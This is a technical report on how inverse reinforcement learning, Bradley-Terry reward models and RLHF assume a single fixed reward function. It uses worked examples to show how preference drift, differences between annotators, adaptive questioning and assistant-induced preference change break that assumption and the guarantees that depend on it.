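# Fixed-reward assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, Bradley-Terry reward models and RLHF

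## Learning a reward from behaviour and from comparisons

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from their behaviour or their choices. It produces a reward function, which gives each outcome or response a number, higher for what the person prefers. Engineers can then train a system to score well on that function. They learn the function from people because a good one is hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even teaching a robot to put a peg in a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward function, and that most real tasks are far more complex.

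Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as recordings of people driving. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons between outputs, then uses that model to train a system. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT. Both methods usually assume that one unchanging reward function produced all the data and will still hold when the system is in use. This report calls this the fixed-reward assumption.

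### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. Gleave and Toyer define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the number of steps. The horizon may be infinite if γ is below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

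Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 at each step when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The transitions follow the room's physics, which the thermostat cannot alter. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and one simple policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. This policy is stationary, meaning it does not change with time.

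Suppose the room starts at 65°F and the heater warms it by 2 degrees a step. Over four steps, this policy takes the room through 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees and receives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a total, or return, of 2. A policy that never turns the heater on receives 0. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so with γ = 0.9 the first policy's return falls to 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 1.54. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

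Reward learning runs in the other direction, from behaviour to reward. An observer who does not know what temperature the room's occupant likes can write down a family of reward functions, "1 within 2 degrees of θ, otherwise 0", and try to find θ from the way the occupant works the switch. In general, the reward parameter θ is the set of numbers that picks out one reward function from a family. It may be a single temperature or all the adjustable weights of a neural network. The true value, θ*, is 70 in this example and has no time index. Gleave and Toyer's reward function depends on the state, the action and the next state, but not separately on time, and Lambert remarks that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a static part of the environment.

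### Demonstrations and comparisons

Evidence about θ comes mainly from demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. A demonstration is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, recorded as a person does the task. In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two trajectories or two responses.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. For a comparison, the set has two members, and the researcher knows both. For a demonstration, the set is every trajectory the person could have produced, and the researcher has to guess what that includes. In their grid-world illustration, a demonstration rules out more reward functions than a comparison does, but a wrong guess about the options can spoil the inference. Demonstrations are easy to collect in bulk, since car makers can record their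 customers' driving. But as Gleave and Toyer explain, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them differ in situations that the demonstrator never met. A researcher can ask for comparisons about exactly those situations, though comparisons take more mental effort from the person.

People do not always pick the option they prefer, so a model of their choices has to leave room for error. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value. For an option c from a set of options:

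P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set.

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of picking a best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the person's average reward is within some margin of the best available and that their choices are otherwise as random as possible.

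With two options, A and B, the sum has only two terms. Set β to 1, which amounts to choosing the unit of reward, and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. The log-odds that A wins equal A's score minus B's score. The two thermostat policies above had returns of 2 and 0, so a person whose choices follow this formula prefers the heated room with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. Returns of 102 and 100 would give the same probability because only the difference matters, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

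### Likelihood and maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimation fits θ to both kinds of data. It chooses the θ for which the model assigns the highest probability to the collected data. This probability is called the likelihood of θ.

In an example with 100 comparisons between options A and B, A wins 88. If d is A's score minus B's, the Bradley-Terry model gives each win for A the probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) and each win for B the probability 1 − p. The likelihood is the product of these 100 probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to work with. The log-likelihood is −43.3 at d = 1, −36.7 at d = 2 and −40.9 at d = 3. It peaks at d = log(88/12) ≈ 1.99, where p equals A's observed share of wins, 0.88. A reward model for language is fitted in the same way to many different pairs, using scores computed by a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize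 the average log-probability of the choices people made.

The likelihood of a demonstrated trajectory is the product of the probability of its starting state, the probability of each transition, and the probability the policy gives each action. If the transitions are known, θ affects the likelihood only through the policy, which is the one a person with reward parameter θ would be likely to follow. In Gleave and Toyer's version, that person maximizes the return plus a bonus for randomizing between actions, so an imperfect demonstration is treated as a partly random choice and still has nonzero probability.

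Some researchers prefer a Bayesian calculation, which multiplies a prior distribution over reward functions by the likelihood to give a probability for every candidate instead of one best guess. The full calculation is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, and much of the work on reward learning uses approximations or the maximum instead. In either case, the standard calculation uses the same θ in every factor of the likelihood, whether a person gave the label in the first week of data collection or the last.

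### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for language models with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors. In the first stage, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict those preferences, using 33,000 prompts. In the third stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. The third stage normally includes a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's response probabilities move away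 from those of a reference policy, usually the model from the first stage. Developers can repeat the second and third stages with fresh comparisons.

In a Markov decision process description of RLHF, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after that action. Lambert points out that this standard form of RLHF has no transitions, since a response does not determine the next prompt, and usually no discounting. The reward function is a fitted model, whereas in the thermostat example it was a rule written into the problem.

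The method did well on the measure it was trained for, labeler preference. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 percent of the time. In a preliminary test, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is some evidence that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of the labelers who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless cautioned that these were the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

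RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's book (November 2026 version) places it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and describes leading models as going through many rounds of training. RLHF's particular role is to train style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys a family of methods that begins with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized problem to fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

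### What a guarantee is

In this literature, a guarantee is a theorem that bounds some kind of error, often with high probability, when certain premises hold. The error may be estimation error, which is the distance between the fitted parameter and θ*, or lost reward, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy when both are scored using θ*. For a system that keeps learning while in use, theorists usually bound the regret, which is the lost reward summed over all rounds so far.

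Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, supply a typical example. They consider n comparisons and a reward function with d parameters, and write θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C does not depend on n. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The premises are that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the features and weights stay within known limits, that the prompts come from a fixed distribution, and that every label follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same θ*. The distance on the left also needs care, because it counts only those directions in which the compared responses differed. If no comparison ever pitted a long answer against a short one, the bound places no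 limit on the error in the weight for length.

A small estimation error in this sense does not ensure a small loss of reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. This happens because the estimated rewards of actions that the data hardly cover can be far too high. A pessimistic version of the method lowers the estimates for such actions, and its loss in the same example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

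If one of a theorem's premises fails, the theorem is still true but its guarantee no longer applies, and the error may be small or very large.

### A request in January and another in June

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Suppose she made the first request in January and the second in June.

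Preferences change often enough for this to matter. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, classifies 1,554 histories, each following one persona's engagement with one category over time. The interest kept renewing in 77 percent of the histories, a new one emerged in 8 percent, and an old one faded in 13 percent. Agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had outdated-stance rates of 37 to 40 percent on the same benchmark. They could find the old evidence but did not reliably judge whether it should still count. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes food delivery tasks for a user who gives up spicy food and pork over time but keeps the same minimum restaurant rating.

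An obvious rule is to follow the latest preference, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) grades assistants by this rule when a newer preference replaces an older one. The rule seems right for someone who no longer likes pork, but much less clearly right for Alice, whose January request was about requests like the one she made in June. It is also not always clear whether a preference has changed at all. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that an assistant that overwrites old memory entries cannot distinguish a preference that has changed from one the user has only withdrawn, while an assistant that keeps everything cannot distinguish a one-off instruction from a standing preference.

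A reward model has less information than an assistant with a memory, since its comparisons usually carry no dates. Suppose Alice compares refusing with ordering 100 times in January and favours refusing 88 times, then in June favours ordering in 88 out of 100 comparisons. Maximum likelihood with a single θ gives the two options equal scores, which doesn't match her choices in either month. What she wants may have changed, or she may want what she always did and June was a long lapse. Perhaps her choices always depended on something the model leaves out, such as her health. Or perhaps five months of conversations with the assistant changed her mind. Assuming a fixed reward rules out, before the data come in, any change in what Alice wants. If she did change, what has the method learned about her, and which of its guarantees still hold?

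## Five conditions that "a fixed reward" combines

The fixed-reward assumption combines five conditions, and the possible explanations for Alice's reversal between January and June conflict with different ones. To state the conditions, let xᵢ be the i-th question a researcher asks (in a comparison, the pair of options), yᵢ the answer, and θ(k, t, π) the reward parameter of person k at time t while policy π is in use. If people give data on several tasks, k stands for one person on one task.

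1. θ is constant over time: θ(k, t, π) = θ(k, t′, π) for all times t and t′.
2. All people and tasks share one θ: θ(k, t, π) = θ(k′, t, π) for all k and k′.
3. θ does not depend on the deployed policy: θ(k, t, π) = θ(k, t, π′) for all policies π and π′.
4. Labels are independent given θ and the questions: P(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier questions and answers, θ) = P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).
5. The questions come from one unchanging distribution ρ: P(xᵢ | earlier questions and answers) = ρ(xᵢ).

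Under conditions 1 to 3, every θ(k, t, π) equals a single θ*. Conditions 4 and 5 then give the probability of the whole dataset as a product:

P(data | θ*) = ∏ ρ(xᵢ) · P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ*).

ρ does not depend on θ*, so it can be left out when maximizing the likelihood. Demonstrations have the same form if xᵢ is the starting state and yᵢ is the trajectory.

Other writers have separated some of these conditions. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick distinguish the presumption that shifts in preference over time do no harm from the presumption that one model can represent many users. They also mention that labelling many examples in a row can shift a person's preferences, although developers treat the labels as independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, has separate entries for annotators whose labels change,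 annotators who disagree, and trained policies whose responses differ from those in the reward model's training data. These three problems are failures of conditions 1, 2 and 5.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Shuffling a dataset before training seems harmless, but treating the order of the data as irrelevant is already a strong assumption. A sequence of answers is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability, so that "refuse, refuse, order" is exactly as likely as "order, refuse, refuse". Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that an infinite exchangeable sequence always behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter at random, once, and then generated each answer independently from it. For a yes-or-no question with m yeses among n answers,

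P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ qᵐ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dF(q),

where q is the hidden probability of a yes and F is its distribution. The converse also holds. Aldous (2009), in *More uses of exchangeability*, describes the usual Bayesian assumption, a hidden parameter with a prior, as logically equivalent to exchangeability.

Suppose q, the probability that Alice chooses refusal, is equally likely to be 0.88 or 0.12. "Refuse, then order" and "order, then refuse" both have probability 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.106. The answers are not independent, since a first refusal raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.79, but only because it is evidence that q is 0.88. For someone who already knows q, the first answer doesn't change the probability of the second, as condition 4 requires.

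The theorem requires a sequence that could go on forever. If an urn holds one red and one blue ball, two draws without replacement are exchangeable but always differ in colour, and no hidden q can produce that. Approximate versions exist for finite sequences.

Alice's answers are clearly not exchangeable once their dates are considered. If order didn't matter, her 100 refusals would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 200 answers, and the chance that 88 or more fell in January would be below one in 10²⁸.

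Inconsistent answers alone are weak evidence of change, because people can give them even when θ is constant. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6 and 20 percent of the time. A constant θ can produce similar rates, since someone who chooses an option with probability 0.88 chooses the other one 12 percent of the time. However, the researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. If order were irrelevant, the gap between sessions would make no difference. The researchers drew nearly all the other comparisons at random from a fixed distribution, so a change in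 the questions probably doesn't explain the result. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could be a considered change of mind or fatigue.

De Finetti's hidden parameter need not be a preference that existed before the choices. Suppose a person starts with no preference between red and blue, and each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. This can be modelled by a Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball, and where each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. Two reds in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, while red then blue and blue then red each have probability 1/6. The urn is exchangeable, as *Do Finetti* (2024) notes, and its draws have the same probabilities as those from a hidden q picked uniformly between 0 and 1. So no number of choices could show whether this person had a preference all along or acquired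 one by choosing.

This supports a complaint in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the field mostly assumes people already have fixed values, which preference data reveal. A fixed hidden parameter can fit the data perfectly even when no such value existed. An experiment could still distinguish the two cases, because adding a red ball by hand changes the later draws from an urn but would not change a fixed q.

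### Annotators who stay the same while the mix changes

Suppose some annotators prefer short answers with probability 0.88, the rest prefer them with probability 0.12, and these probabilities never change. In January the first group supplies 80 percent of the labels, and short answers win 73 percent of comparisons. By June the first group supplies only 30 percent, and short answers win 35 percent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to each month would score short answers 0.98 above long ones in January and 0.63 below them in June. Condition 1 holds for every person, but condition 2 fails.

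*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) would treat this as drift. It gives the Bradley-Terry reward a time index, r(x, a, t) for response a to prompt x at time t, and lists a changed audience as one cause of shifting preferences, alongside new information and social influence. To estimate the present reward, its method gives older labels exponentially less weight. That is reasonable if the aim is to please whoever is labelling now, but it discards good evidence about the January majority, who still want short answers. If the labels carry annotators' names, a better remedy is to give each person a separate θ. This treats the order of each person's answers as irrelevant without treating the people as interchangeable in every respect. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) explains how de Finetti's theorem then leads to a hierarchical model,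 in which each person's parameter comes from a common distribution.

Condition 2 can also fail without any visible change. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the date. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. In their hypothetical example, 80 percent of a college admissions chatbot's users come from high-income families and have little interest in the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A chatbot trained on the pooled comparisons would mention the grant less to everyone. The data could be stable from month to month while the chatbot consistently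 served low-income students badly.

### A new fact and an empty stomach

Suppose Alice gives a seafood dish +1 for its taste and −3 if it will make her ill, and gives the alternative 0. When she learns that she is allergic to seafood, the dish's score falls from 1 to −2 and the probability that she picks it falls from 0.73 to 0.12, even though she cares about taste and illness exactly as much as before.

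Whether her θ has changed depends on what θ describes. If θ consists of her weights on taste and illness, it hasn't changed, so condition 1 holds. But if the data omit what she knew at the time, condition 4 fails, because her last few answers help to predict the next one even for someone who knows the weights. If θ consists of a score for each dish, it has changed, so condition 1 fails. The version with weights has a practical advantage because it predicts that she will go back to the seafood if the allergy test turns out to be wrong.

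Carroll and colleagues leave open whether a change of belief counts as a change of reward. Their reward parameter covers a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs, because current methods do not separate beliefs from preferences, but they find it strange to call a pure change of belief a change of reward. The distinction also matters when inferring rewards from demonstrations. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated an observer who wrongly assumed that a learner was no longer learning. After 181 demonstrations, the observer gave the true reward function, one of 25 candidates, barely more than its initial 4 percent probability.

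Hunger is an easier case. Alice wants her assistant to bring breakfast at eight but not at nine, when she has just eaten. Let h be 1 when she is hungry and 0 when she is full, and let the reward be 3h − 1 for serving breakfast and 0 for not serving it. The reward for serving is 2 at eight and −1 at nine, so she accepts with probability 0.88 at eight and 0.27 at nine. If the state description includes h, one fixed reward function explains both answers, so condition 1 holds. If it leaves h out, the fitted score falls between 2 and −1 and is wrong at both times.

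Recording hunger does not guarantee condition 5, however. If a researcher collects every comparison just before lunch and the assistant then works all day, the questions in training and in use come from different distributions. For condition 1, a detailed enough state can account for any change of preference, as Carroll and colleagues prove, but someone must first decide whose evaluation counts.

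### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Researchers often choose the next question based on the answers so far, since this can save a lot of labelling. Suppose Alice is indifferent between dishes A and B and always picks each with probability 1/2. A researcher asks her two questions, and the first is to choose between A and B. If she picks B, the second question is the same; if she picks A, it is about two other dishes.

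A's share of wins over B is then 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 0 with probability 1/4. The average is 0.625, although the true probability is 0.5. Alice's θ never changed, and her answers were independent given the questions, so conditions 1 and 4 hold. Condition 5 fails because the second question depended on the first answer.

The likelihood is still correct, because the researcher's rule for choosing questions depends on earlier answers and not directly on θ, so it drops out of the maximization just as ρ did. But the claim that the observed share is right on average no longer holds, and neither does any proof that treats the question-answer pairs as independent draws. Repeated rounds of RLHF have this structure, since annotators compare responses from a policy that earlier labels helped to train.

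### An assistant that wins its user over

To find out whether a system changes what people prefer, a researcher has to vary the system, preferably at random. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whether or not participants had originally wanted an AI.

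Condition 3 fails for a reward model that scores the two kinds of partner directly. It is less clear that the participants' underlying values changed. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so they may have learned something about it, as Alice learned about her allergy. They also made the second choice straight after the conversation. A 28-day study by the same team, with OpenAI, addressed the timing and found that daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

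In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one language model that ranged from cold and relationship-avoiding to warm and relationship-seeking. At the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. A reward model fitted to first impressions would overestimate how engaging people find a warm assistant after a month. Helpfulness ratings showed no clear gap between the two kinds of model at the start or later, so condition 3 may fail for engagement but approximately hold for helpfulness.

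Policy dependence differs from drift, which would happen whatever the system did. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) makes the data distribution a function of the deployed model but keeps that function fixed, so a company that deploys the same model in January and June must get the same distribution both times. If each conversation counts as a new deployment, Kirk and colleagues' participants do not fit this description, because the same model received different ratings in the first session and the twentieth. Their θ depended on the history of policies they had interacted with.

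### The objection that every model idealizes

RLHF can work even if no real dataset satisfies all five conditions, just as other statistical models can be useful when their assumptions are false. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers by a wide margin, for example. Whether a false condition does damage depends on the claim being made. Choosing questions adaptively biases a simple average but leaves the likelihood intact. A bound on estimation error for labels collected before deployment does not require condition 3, but a promise that users will still be satisfied after six months with the assistant requires it or a substitute.

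Existing theorems relax only some of the conditions. Son and colleagues let θ change up to a limit, but they keep the distribution of prompts fixed and judge the policy by the reward at the end of data collection. Perdomo and colleagues let the model affect the data, provided that it always does so in the same way. Neither guarantee covers a user whose preferences drift on their own and also change in response to the assistant.

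## One reward behind all demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

Four methods published between 2000 and 2008 shaped inverse reinforcement learning, and each uses a single reward function. Most of their results lose their meaning if the demonstrators wanted different things. The exception is a guarantee about matching average behaviour, which still holds but is weaker than it first appears.

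To compare the methods, suppose each person starts in a hall and walks into the room on the left or the room on the right, which ends the episode. Half of the people want something in the left room, so their reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. The other half have the opposite rewards. Everyone enters the room they want, so each person earns 1, and half of the demonstrations go left. One person who changed their mind halfway through data collection would produce the same demonstrations.

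### Inequalities on one reward vector

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that would make a known policy optimal. Suppose θ is a vector with one reward for each state, Pₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and the actions are labelled so that the policy takes action 1 in every state. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, with discount factor γ. The vector of values V satisfies V = θ + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹θ.

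Lecture notes by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition for optimality. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better next states on average, which means that P₁V ≥ PₐV for every action a. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹θ ≥ 0 for every action a.

The method assumes a single reward, because the same θ has to satisfy the inequalities for all states and actions. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. They also added a penalty on large rewards, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, encourages a solution with nonzero rewards in only a few states.

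In the two-room example, going left is optimal only if the left room's reward is at least as high as the right room's, and going right is optimal only if the reverse holds. If a researcher imposes both conditions, the two rewards must be equal, although nobody in the example values the rooms equally. Neither choice is then better than the other, so the penalty pushes both rewards to zero.

### A policy that does not change with time

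Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the inequalities with probabilities. In their model, the expert's reward function comes from a known prior distribution, and the data are a list of states and actions (s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ). They make two assumptions about the expert's behaviour:

1. The expert tries to maximize total reward under θ. This excludes an expert who sometimes acts at random to explore, for example.
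2. The expert follows a stationary policy, one that is "invariant w.r.t. time" and does not depend on earlier actions or observations.

They use the second assumption to write the likelihood as a product:

P(data | θ) = P((s₁, a₁) | θ) · P((s₂, a₂) | θ) · … · P((sₖ, aₖ) | θ).

They use the first to motivate the form of each factor. Let Q\*(s, a, θ) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each factor is proportional to exp(α · Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ, θ)), which is a Boltzmann model with α in place of β. Multiplying the factors adds their exponents, so the exponent for the whole dataset is α · Σ Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ, θ), with the same θ in every term. If the expert's reward could change, each term would need the reward at the time of that action.

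A fixed reward does not require a stationary policy. Someone who is still learning a task changes their policy while wanting the same thing. A deadline can also change the policy, and Gleave and Toyer let the policy depend on the time step when the horizon is finite, even though θ stays constant. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments varied the expert's skill but gave each expert a single reward function. One simulated expert had stopped learning just short of the optimal policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases, Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's did.

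With 50 demonstrations of going left, 50 of going right and α = 1, the likelihood peaks where the two rooms have equal rewards. A reward difference of 1 in either direction makes these demonstrations about 160,000 times less likely. More data of the same kind would concentrate the posterior further on an indifferent expert, even though every demonstrator had a strong preference.

The product also fails because the pooled actions are not independent. Suppose there are two halls in a row, and half of the people want left and go left in both, while the other half want right and go right in both. The first turn then reveals which reward a person has. But the fitted policy goes left with probability 1/2 in each hall, so it gives left-right and right-left a probability of 1/4 each, even though nobody took those routes.

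### One set of weights for 25 taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. If f(ζ) is the vector of total features along a path ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, then the reward of the path is θ · f(ζ). When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of the path is

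P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ′)) over all possible paths. Their principle is to choose the most random distribution over paths that has the same average features as the demonstrations. This turns out to be the same as maximizing Σ log P(ζᵢ | θ) over the demonstrated paths, and the single reward enters as the θ that all the terms of this sum share.

The two models can predict different behaviour from the same reward. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin with the same turn. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time, like Ramachandran and Amir's, gives 1/2 to the route that begins with a different turn and 1/4 to each of the others.

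The best θ maximizes the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, where log P(ζ | θ) = θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ). The gradient of log Z(θ) is the average feature vector under the model, so the gradient of the average log-likelihood is the demonstrations' average features minus the model's. It is zero when the two averages match. In the two-room example, they match when the model gives going left a probability of one half, so the two rooms again get equal weights.

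The researchers applied the method to location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks at all times of day. Each trip had its own destination, but they assumed that the weights were the same for every destination, so they could use all the trips to learn a single set. They call the result the drivers' collective utility function. On 7,403 test trips, the model's predicted route shared an average of 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route.

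So one pooled reward can be a useful approximation. But the comparison did not include a model with separate weights for each driver or time of day, so it does not show how much pooling reduced accuracy.

The original method suits settings where each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map. Gleave and Toyer explain that when outcomes are random, maximizing the randomness of whole paths biases the method towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. The later maximum causal entropy method counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. In its derivation, θ first appears as a set of penalties for failing to match the demonstrations' average features, and is only later interpreted as a set of reward weights. The calculation can therefore produce weights from the averages alone, whether or not any demonstrator had those weights.

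### What matching average behaviour guarantees

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already based a guarantee on matching features. They assume some "true" reward θ\* · φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of k known features between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights in θ\* add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are its expected discounted feature totals, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)], so the policy's value is θ\* · μ(π).

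Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that a policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of them. For any weights θ within the limit,

|θ · μ(π̃) − θ · μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and it holds for every allowed θ. It does not require that θ\* produced the demonstrations or that the expert acted optimally.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy by repeating two steps. It first finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The designer can inspect the resulting policies and pick one, or mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each episode.

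In the two-room example, with one feature for each room, μ_E is (0.5, 0.5). If the algorithm starts with a policy that goes left, whose feature expectations are (1, 0), it first guesses a higher reward for the right room. The second policy therefore goes right, an equal mixture of the two policies matches μ_E exactly, and the algorithm stops. If it had started with the policy that goes right, it would have guessed a higher reward for the left room. The guess depends only on the starting policy, so it cannot be an estimate of what the demonstrators wanted. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward and that the guarantee does not require it to.

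The mixed policy earns 0.5 under each of the two rewards, whereas every demonstrator earned 1 under their own reward. This is consistent with the guarantee because the mixed policy still matches the demonstrators' average. Under the left-room reward, for example, half of the demonstrators earn 1 and half earn 0, which averages to 0.5.

The same reasoning works in general. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

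m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. This number follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. For each feature, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε/(2√k) is at most 2exp(−mε²(1 − γ)²/(2k)), and adding up the chances for all k features gives the formula. For two features, a single scored step (γ = 0), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires 1,753 demonstrations.

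Hoeffding's inequality holds even when independent demonstrations come from different distributions. Suppose demonstrator i has weights θᵢ and feature expectations μᵢ, and let μ̄ be the average of the μᵢ. If the demonstrations are independent and come from the same environment, the matched policy is worth at least θ · μ̄ − ε for any one fixed θ, so it does nearly as well as the average demonstrator when all are evaluated with the same θ.

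If each person judges by their own reward instead, the matched policy can do worse. With exact matching, its average shortfall is

(1/m) Σ θᵢ · (μᵢ − μ̄).

This is a covariance between what people want and what they do. If people with different rewards all behave the same way, the covariance is zero and pooling their demonstrations introduces no error. In the two-room example, every term is 0.5.

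Matching is not always the best use of pooled data either. Suppose 80 percent of people want the left room and 20 percent want the right room.

| Policy | Earned by people who want left | Earned by people who want right | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person chooses for themselves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched policy (left 80 percent of the time) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

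Ramachandran and Amir prove that, given a probability distribution over reward functions, the optimal policy for the average reward function has the lowest expected loss. This explains the last row. Here the average reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so that policy always goes left. No policy can average more than 0.8 without information about the person, but always going left gives the minority no reward.

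The guarantee also holds, in the same limited sense, if preferences change after the data is collected. If everyone comes to want the left room, the half-and-half policy from the original example still earns 0.5, which is what the old demonstrations would earn under the new reward. A person choosing for themselves now would earn 1. The bound does not apply if people start to care about something outside the known features, such as how warm each room is.

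### Recovering the reward from several environments

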